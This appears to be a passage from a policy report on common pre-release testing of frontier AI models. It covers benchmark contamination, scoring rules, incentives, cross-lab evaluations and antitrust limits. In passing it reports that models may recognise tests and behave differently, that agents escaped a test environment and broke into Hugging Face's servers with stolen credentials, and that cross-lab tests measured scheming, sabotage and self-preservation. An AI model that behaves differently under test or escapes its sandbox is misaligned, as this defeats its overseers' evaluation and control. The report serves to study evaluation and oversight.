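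The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90% chance of detecting such a difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With the expected rates, n is about 72, close to the 75 the researchers planned. But if 6.6% succeed without AI and a model doubles this to 13.2%, n rises to about 350, so the trial would need roughly 700 people.

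The study of Paige Prostate avoided this problem because each of its 16 pathologists read every slide both with and without the software, which produced 2,736 readings of cancer slides in each condition. In the laboratory trial, each person provided one result for the main comparison, because a novice who has spent eight weeks learning a skill cannot unlearn it and start again without the model.

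Such a trial is also slow. Two of the companies released new models during the eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. The results are of little use for judging the far more capable models of late 2026. Developers could not run a trial with 700 people before every release, but they could occasionally run one together to find out which quick tests predict success in the laboratory. The Forum was already involved in this trial as a funder with a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

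Even a perfect trial would only measure how much a model helps a novice. Someone would still have to decide how much help is unacceptable, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much is enough to matter.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that limit what it can establish. Participants worked on separate tasks and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined attacker might use the models better than the participants did, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for analysis. The authors therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

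### Agreeing on reports before tests

Developers who cannot yet agree on which tests to run could still agree on how to describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. One precedent for the checklist is CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials that Hong and colleagues followed.

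STREAM has 28 items, some of which apply only to certain tests. A developer should state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how it brought out the model's abilities and how many times it ran the test. It should describe how people performed on the same questions, or explain why it has no such comparison. It should also state what result would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

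McCaslin and colleagues give an example that shows why this is needed. When OpenAI reported on its o3 model, it used a published test of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. The new version was harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with earlier results, and without a full description they could not repeat the test.

Some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

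The STREAM reporting standard covers only the quality of the report, so a company could meet it by honestly describing an easy test. But readers would then be able to see that the test was easy, which they often cannot do now. Companies should also find reporting the easiest thing to agree on, since none of them has to give up its own methods.

Nobody has yet shown that STREAM has improved developers' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, but these came out before the standard. Applying it to reports from 2026 would be more informative.

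Government institutes have also started to agree on methods. In July 2026 their international network, NAAIMES, issued guidance on automated tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It begins with how to define an evaluation's objective and select suitable tests. Similarly, in pathology, the EMPAIA committee published advice on methods and reporting before the validation service had run its first programs.

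### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Some people want to go much further and make developers prove a model is safe before they release it. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the FDA's. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Hinton argued that a drug company must convince the regulator before it sells a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least the same requirement.

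The White House briefly considered something similar. In May, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying a process for releasing models after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Trump signed in June instead states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, and it limits the government's early access to 30 days, down from 90 in a previous draft.

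Critics object first to delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article also says that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. That comparison is unfair to the FDA, because the 10 to 15 years include discovering and developing the drug. AEI, a free-market think tank, expects mandatory vetting to add little security while harming innovation and competition.

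The critics also object that models, unlike pills, have no specific use. The history of propranolol supports this objection. The FDA approved the drug for one purpose and then, ten years later, for others, basing each decision on evidence about particular patients. Regulators can judge whether a drug is safe only once they know who will take it and why. An approval system for frontier models would need a list of uses or threat scenarios, and Hinton's proposal, as reported, does not include one.

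Supporters of approval have recognised part of this problem. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that the FDA's methods suit finished applications best and may be intractably difficult to apply to the underlying models. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme for approving frontier models and lists several measures that governments should seriously pursue before introducing it.

Medicine also relies on monitoring after approval, because doctors prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA never reviewed and some side effects appear only when large numbers of people take a drug. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, where reports to a public database helped reveal cases of heart inflammation. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. The FDA is now asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI product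 goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

That exchange makes sense for harms that begin small and that people can report and correct. If a model gives poor advice about contracts, lawyers will notice, and the developer can fix it. It makes much less sense for an engineered epidemic, where the first report might come too late. For such cases, Wang and colleagues would make an exception and accept rules on the model itself if rules on its use were impractical, the danger was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of regulating the model outweighed the harms. Help with biological weapons could meet these conditions, as could some cyberattacks. For most other uses, a hospital, law firm or software company can test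 the product it intends to use on its own work.

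## Whether a shared test stays valid once developers know it

A common test gives every developer the same target. Homeyer and colleagues trace the EMPAIA committee's rule against reusing or publishing test data to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its meaning when people use it as a target.

### How reuse inflates a score

Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a program that are all equally good, each correct on 90% of cases in the long run. It scores them on the same 400 cases and keeps the best. Luck alone will spread the scores out, with a standard deviation of:

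√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

If the versions make independent errors, the highest of 20 scores averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 92.8%, which is 2.8 points above its true value, even though nobody has cheated and no version has seen the answers. The table shows how this effect, in percentage points, depends on the number of versions and the size of the test.

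| Versions compared | 400 cases | 1,600 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Versions of one program usually miss many of the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 2.8 points shrink to about 2.0. The same arithmetic also applies to a ranking of rival companies. If 20 developers each submit one model and the models are all equally good, the winner will look better than it is, even though each model was tested only once.

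The error can grow when developers change a program in response to its scores. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly modified and retrained several kinds of program and tested them each time on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. A method called Thresholdout, which adds random noise and limits what each test reveals, reduced the error but made the scores less certain.

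Companies still want to reuse test data because good medical data are expensive. Innolitics' *How to Avoid $100k AI/ML Mistake* suggests that collecting a new test set could cost a company $100,000 to $500,000. It quotes FDA guidance that is more lenient than the EMPAIA committee's rule. Under this guidance, a company reusing test data should keep its developers from seeing results for individual cases and subgroups, if necessary with a "firewall" between them and the staff who run the test. According to Innolitics, anyone on the team can often open the data at any time, and nobody keeps a record of it.

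### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Frontier developers have used one common test until it was no longer useful. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard way to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

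Each task comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. It then writes a fix, and hidden automatic checks test whether the fix works without breaking the rest of the software. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 82. In 49 tasks, the checks rejected correct solutions for lacking a particular detail, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the checks covered work that the description had not asked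 for. One task described a single bug, but its checks also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the test. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI audited tasks that were difficult for a model, so the proportion of faulty tasks in the whole test is probably lower than the 59% in the audit.

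The other problem was contamination, meaning that the test material had been in the models' training data. The projects and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three sometimes reproduced original fixes or details of the descriptions word for word. Google's model once did this when given only a task's identification number.

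Each fault made the other worse. When a check requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a good programmer who is new to the project will fail, while a model that has memorized the original fix will pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. On one, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the task didn't mention and the software release that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI did not show that memorization explained all 31, but even some of those points could change the order of closely matched models.

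OpenAI competes on this test and has an interest in how people read the scores, but it published evidence against its own model as well as its rivals'. The research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* adds that the group significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026. The same model could therefore score differently before and after that date.

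OpenAI now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The company found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI reports results on the public part of that test, which could become contaminated in the same way.

### How the scoring rule changes the conclusion

A test with new questions and correct answers can still mislead people if its scoring rule does not match what they want to know. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models.

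The usual score is the share of single answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter one, the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. If a model gets a prompt right c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four prompts. A prompt with five correct answers out of six scores 83% under the usual rule but only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, under the strict one. Even if the model answers the other three prompts correctly every time, the family scores 33%.

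The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% under the strict rule. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency.

Which rule is better depends on the decision. A company that wants a model to process invoices unattended needs to know whether it is right every time, while a tester worried about misuse needs to know whether it succeeds at least once in many attempts. By the second measure, every model in the study scored between 98.5% and 100%. Organisers should choose the rule before they see any results, because afterwards each developer will prefer the rule that favours its own model.

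Results also depend on other settings, such as how much users let a model reason before it answers. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on consistency and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At the low setting, the older model scored higher, 80.9% to 74.3%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and unfinished answers as failures. Counting them as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

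The scores do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail during development. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly without tools, but nobody measured whether they could answer correctly 16 times in a row. A Google model graded the answers, but OpenAI's models ranked first and second, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

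### Models that change and models that recognise tests

Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished writing their prompts in late July 2026, four months before the paper appeared. They had used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to help select prompts, but it was no longer available by the time of the test because Google had begun sending its users' requests to a successor. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the product's name stays the same.

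The AI Security Institute suggests retesting a model when its developer makes a significant change, such as connecting it to web search or allowing customers to train it further. It also suggests retesting after important developments elsewhere. If someone publishes better software for running AI agents or a new way around safeguards, a model can become more dangerous even though its developer has changed nothing.

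Medical regulators deal with a milder version of this problem. A US law of December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with its product. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will carry it out and test it, and assess the benefits and risks. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts.

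The manufacturer should compare each update with both the original product and the latest version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update is allowed to lose one point of sensitivity compared with the last, ten updates could lose ten points in total. The manufacturer also sets the pass mark in advance, keeps the test data away from its developers and holds back any change that fails. Users should learn what has changed.

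In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as its change plan allows. But if the retrained version can also predict instability, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, it must apply again. Frontier developers face something like the second case with each major release, because new models can gain abilities that nobody listed in advance. A change plan would suit a small repair to a safeguard much better than a new generation of models.

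Kim (2026), a law and computer science researcher at Ohio State University, argues that the FDA's medical device rules do not suit even medical AI. The rules rely on equivalence, which means comparing a new device with one already on sale, and Kim considers this incompatible with how machine learning works. The same concern applies when frontier developers judge a new model against an older one whose risk they know. That comparison can miss a danger if the tests cover only what the older model could do.

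Unlike pathology software, a frontier model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it may underestimate how often its models recognise tests. Adding questions does not solve this, because a larger test only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

### What the remedies cost

Private questions protect a test from contamination, but someone has to write them from scratch. OpenAI cites GDPval, for which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Much of what is written also has to be discarded. Kelly and colleagues rejected 115 of 251 prompt families because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults, even though at least three out of four people could solve the original prompt in each family.

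An easier precaution is for organisers to add a canary string, an unusual piece of text, to the test files. Developers can then find the files and remove them from training data, but only if they search for the string.

Keeping a test private also depends on where it runs. EMPAIA could run vendors' programs itself and withhold the slides. With a closed frontier model, the questions usually go to the developer's servers, where the company could keep a copy. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. Such a promise is easy to make, but outsiders would find it hard to check. A neutral host could instead run the model on its own computers, but it would need expensive hardware and very strong security, and the developer would have to hand over the model, its most valuable property. A workable compromise might be to use a sealed part of the developer's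 data centre that the host controls during the test.

The host of a shared test should not be one of the competitors. Google DeepMind keeps most of Humanity's First Exam private while competing with the two other companies whose models it ranks. Its results may be fair, but rivals cannot inspect the hidden prompts to confirm this.

Organisers can replace questions regularly, which limits the damage if some leak. But the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Reviewers had judged that all four prompts in one family of spatial puzzles followed the same logic, yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That prompt accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together accounted for 11. If a test had used one of the easier prompts one year and the hard one the next, models would have seemed to get worse.

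Sampling error also makes it harder to compare scores from different years. If a model is right 90% of the time and takes a different 400-question test each year, the difference between two years' scores has a margin of error of about 4.2 points. Organisers can repeat some questions to link the tests, but the repeated questions are the ones most likely to have leaked.

Fixed elicitation rules prevent testers from giving one model careful preparation and another the default settings, but identical settings can still be unfair. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon was about as consistent at low effort as at its highest setting, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 points. Before a test begins, the AI Security Institute writes down how it will adjust prompts and tools, but it leaves the final prompts open. A common protocol could similarly give every model the same preparation time and practice tasks.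 This would take more staff than running one script.

Shared software can reduce the work. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* offers free guidance on the computers, security and records needed for large tests. It also describes a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect, the institute's testing software. Someone must still maintain the tools as models change.

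Retesting keeps results current, and some of it is cheap. For example, software can grade the 3,264 short answers that each model gives on Humanity's First Exam. Studies with human participants cost far more, so the AI Security Institute starts with quick automated tests and moves to slower ones if the results are worrying. A common test could handle model updates the same way.

Every retest gives the developer another score to learn from. Organisers could slow this down by releasing only an overall result, but developers would then find it harder to fix faults. EMPAIA's service instead provides detailed reports, which help vendors improve but also reveal more about the hidden slides.

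Monitoring a model in use can reveal failures that the test missed, including those that appear only when the model detects no sign of a test. The FDA expects manufacturers to track the safety and performance of updated devices, and asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. Frontier developers have extensive records of use, but these contain private conversations, and nobody has marked the correct answers. Outsiders can check a developer's findings only if the developer gives them access. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

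### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Engineers could read the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they were able to find checks that rejected correct solutions, a fault the original reviewers had missed. Keeping the tasks private would have given models less chance to memorise the answers, but it would also have prevented outside programmers from noticing the faulty checks. A private test therefore needs especially careful review, partly by people who did not write it.

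Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their prompts and kept 432 private. Models ranked in nearly the same order on the public sample as on the full test, with a correlation of 0.97, so researchers can learn something about the full test from the sample. Organisers can also compare public and private scores over time. If a new model improves much more on the public prompts than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones, perhaps by accident.

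Developers need to see some of the evidence, because they cannot fix a weakness that an evaluator does not describe. The AI Security Institute is still working out how much to tell companies so that they can trust and act on its results without learning its full method.

Organisers could publish each set of programming or general knowledge questions after retiring it, so critics could check old results, even if they had to wait a year or two. Questions about biological weapons may remain dangerous to publish for much longer. A second institution with secure facilities could review those, but the public would still have to trust both institutions.

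## What would lead rival developers to accept a common test

Even a well-designed test is of little use if developers can decline it and have no reason to take part. Pathology vendors had several reasons to cooperate, but only some of those reasons apply to frontier developers.

### The vendors' reasons

The most direct reason was cost. EMPAIA's common interface saved vendors repeated integration work. Its validation service used the same interface, so vendors that had adopted it to save money had already done much of the work needed for a shared test. Frontier developers would save much less, because customers already reach their models over the internet and each company has its own testing software. For them, a common test would mostly be an extra expense, although it might replace some of the separate tests that institutes and private evaluators now run.

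Vendors also faced the same regulators. Zerbe and colleagues call approval a major hurdle, especially for small vendors. Some companies avoided it by selling their programs for research only. The others all benefited from common advice on test data.

Frontier developers have a partial equivalent in the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice. American law gives them less reason to agree on a test. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but doesn't prescribe tests, and the federal tests of hacking ability are voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, which annoyed smaller developers. A company that has not seen the framework cannot prepare for the same test as its larger rivals.

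The vendors' shared customers were hospitals, whose administrators need to know how a program performs across all patients. EMPAIA built a prototype portal to show them this kind of information. Businesses that buy frontier models also want comparisons. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expected tests of each other's models to help businesses choose between them. But these buyers care less about whether a model helps with weapons, so their demand gives developers little reason to accept tests for that.

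A government buys software and also has to protect the public. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with a "procurement gate", a condition developers would have to meet before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate and the proposed audits depend on earlier steps OpenAI left out. For example, someone has to write a test before officials can reject a model for failing it.

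Insurers could offer cheaper cover for tested models. This might work for ordinary losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because insurers could learn from past claims whether good scores go with fewer losses. There are no past claims for an epidemic started with a model's help, and the damage could exceed what any developer or insurer could pay. Investors would also lose money in a disaster, but they profit when a company releases its model before its rivals do.

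Public money paid for EMPAIA's staff, so no vendor had to fund work that would also help its competitors. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute could provide publicly funded staff for a common test of frontier models.

Frontier developers probably have more to fear than pathology vendors from customers losing trust in the whole industry. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and in August Meta became the third large developer to report one. Customers who read about all three may become wary of every company's agents, including those with better safeguards.

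In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) links the plan to rising fears about AI and reports that it is modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to start the body by early 2027 without government oversight. The financial regulator, FINRA, is also private, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency supervises it. Without similar backing, an AI standards body could not stop a member that expected a bad result from leaving.

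### An example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to take a common test before releasing a model. The numbers are illustrative changes in profit, in millions of dollars, compared with neither company taking the test.

- The test costs each company that takes it 20 in staff time and delay.
- If both take it, cautious customers who had held back start to buy, which earns each company 40.
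- If only one takes it, the cautious customers still hold back. The other company releases its model first and takes 30 in sales from its rival.

If both take the test, each therefore gains 20. If only A takes it, A loses 50 and B gains 30. The last two columns add a requirement from a large customer or a regulator, under which any untested company loses 25 or 60.

| Who takes the test | No requirement | Untested companies lose 25 | Untested companies lose 60 |
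|---|---|---|---|
| Both | A +20, B +20 | A +20, B +20 | A +20, B +20 |
| Only A | A −50, B +30 | A −50, B +5 | A −50, B −30 |
| Only B | A +30, B −50 | A +5, B −50 | A −30, B −50 |
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A −25, B −25 | A −60, B −60 |

Without a requirement, neither company takes the test, even though both would be better off if both took it. If B takes it, A earns 30 by skipping it and 20 by taking it. If B skips it, A loses 50 by taking it and nothing by skipping it. A therefore does better by skipping the test whatever B does, and the same is true of B.

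If a testing requirement penalises untested companies by 25, each company's choice depends on the other's. A will take the test if it expects B to, since 20 is better than 5. Otherwise, A will skip the test, since losing 25 is better than losing 50. A neutral organiser could help by getting both companies to commit at the same time. With a penalty of 60, each company does better by taking the test whatever its rival does. In general, the penalty must exceed 10 to persuade a company whose rival takes the test, and 50 to persuade one whose rival does not.

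The companies must also believe that the customer would refuse to buy from untested companies even when no tested one was available. Otherwise, both could skip the test and lose nothing.

Companies are less likely to agree on a common test when they expect different results. Suppose A expects the better score, and publishing the results would move another 40 in sales from B to A. If both took the test, A would gain 60 and B would lose 20. B would refuse any voluntary agreement, and would take the test only if the penalty for refusing were above 50. The HER2 study in pathology avoided this problem by keeping the products anonymous.

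A test that can hold up a release is even harder to agree on. If it cost each company 100 instead of 20, each would lose 60 by taking it and would have no commercial reason to agree to it, even if they trusted each other completely.

Two companies that expect to release many models might keep testing without an outside requirement. With the original numbers, A gains an extra 10 by skipping the test once while B takes it, but if B responds by skipping all later tests, A gives up 20 on every later release. For this to keep both companies testing, each would need to see whether the other had taken the test and under what conditions.

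### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated by running their own internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Both published their findings in August. Each company chose its own questions and scoring, so they did not use a common test.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It used Anthropic's public interface. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering, and it examined four kinds of behaviour:

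- Following the right instructions. A company that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, which users may try to override. The Claude models resisted best when the two conflicted, slightly ahead of o3.
- Resisting attempts to get around safeguards. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, however, they were about level with o3 after OpenAI had corrected errors by the software that graded the answers.
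- Avoiding invented facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused less often but invented more. The models could not look anything up on the web.
- Avoiding deceptive plans. The tests caught o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scheming least often. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first than when it did not.

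Anthropic's tests of the OpenAI models covered misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Some of the prompts also came from people who had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Running those prompts on Claude showed whether it shared the weaknesses, but could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. All the tests deliberately put models in difficult situations, so the failure rates do not predict how often models fail in ordinary use.

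The exercise still gave OpenAI test coverage it could not easily have produced alone, because Anthropic's tests included unusual situations, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's did not emphasise. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but said more standardisation would make future rounds easier. It suggested that independent evaluators and government institutes could help.

The companies also risked little. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the findings appeared. The exercise is good evidence that rivals will share low-risk tests of existing products, but it does not show whether they would accept a test that could delay the release of their next one.

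OpenAI called its joint exercise with Anthropic the "first major cross-lab exercise", but the two companies do not seem to have announced a second. Anthropic has continued to test rivals' models. In the summer of 2026, it ran simulations to see whether AI agents would take harmful actions on their own, using its models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese developers, according to Anthropic (2026). A company can test its rivals' public models without their consent, but it cannot see their unreleased versions.

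### The dismissals at OpenAI

A common test before release would require employees to tell outsiders about unreleased models, failed tests and weak safeguards. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed how risky such conversations can be for the people involved.

OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

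OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were or connect the dismissals with METR.

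The three gave a different account in a four-page letter published on 8 October and in separate statements, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak reported being told in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said OpenAI had objected to her opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

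All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

Without the evidence behind OpenAI's accusations, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The company may have had good grounds, since even a well-meaning employee can share too much. Outside testing continued, and SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. But employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. Developers that join a common test could agree in writing what their staff may share, and name someone outside the testing team whom staff and the evaluator can approach if they disagree.

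### What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals. American courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition overall. Joint work on technical standards usually falls under this rule. It is safest when outsiders can take part, the organisers publish the standard, and companies do not use it to exclude a rival or exchange information about prices and future plans.

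Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard is normally lawful if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free not to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms.

Developers could probably agree on how to run the Virology Capabilities Test. They could publish the protocol and let each company decide how to respond to its own score. The legal risk would rise if they also agreed not to release any model above a certain score, because they would jointly be keeping products off the market. An agreement to delay all new models by six months would be even riskier.

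A good motive may not protect an agreement among rivals from antitrust law. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the ruling to argue that agencies should not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition.

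On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Less than a week later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement and arguing that a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The allegation is unproven, and public statements of support may not amount to an agreement. Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem in his essay and wanted the government to at least enable talks between the companies.

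AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

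A senior American official was less definite and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

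Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Several instead wanted guidance from the Department of Justice or the FTC, which a company can request by describing a plan and asking whether the agency would object. The two agencies were revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, when the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) appeared in July. In mid-November the experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

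The companies can adopt a common test without waiting for an exemption if they agree only on how to measure. A legislature could then set the threshold for release, or each customer could set its own required score. Either could change the companies' incentives, as in the example, without an agreement among them to hold back products.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The American forums have so far left out Chinese developers. All six companies on the Frontier Model Forum's board are American, and so are the six that Duball lists as signing the Joint Commitment. China's Zhipu AI was among 16 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies, and none is Chinese.

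The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI in the United States and Mistral in France, as well as DeepSeek in China, and ranks Mistral last. Mistral has nevertheless signed the EU's Code of Practice. A law can apparently get even a company that outsiders consider weak on safety to sign up, although signing does not by itself improve the company's models.

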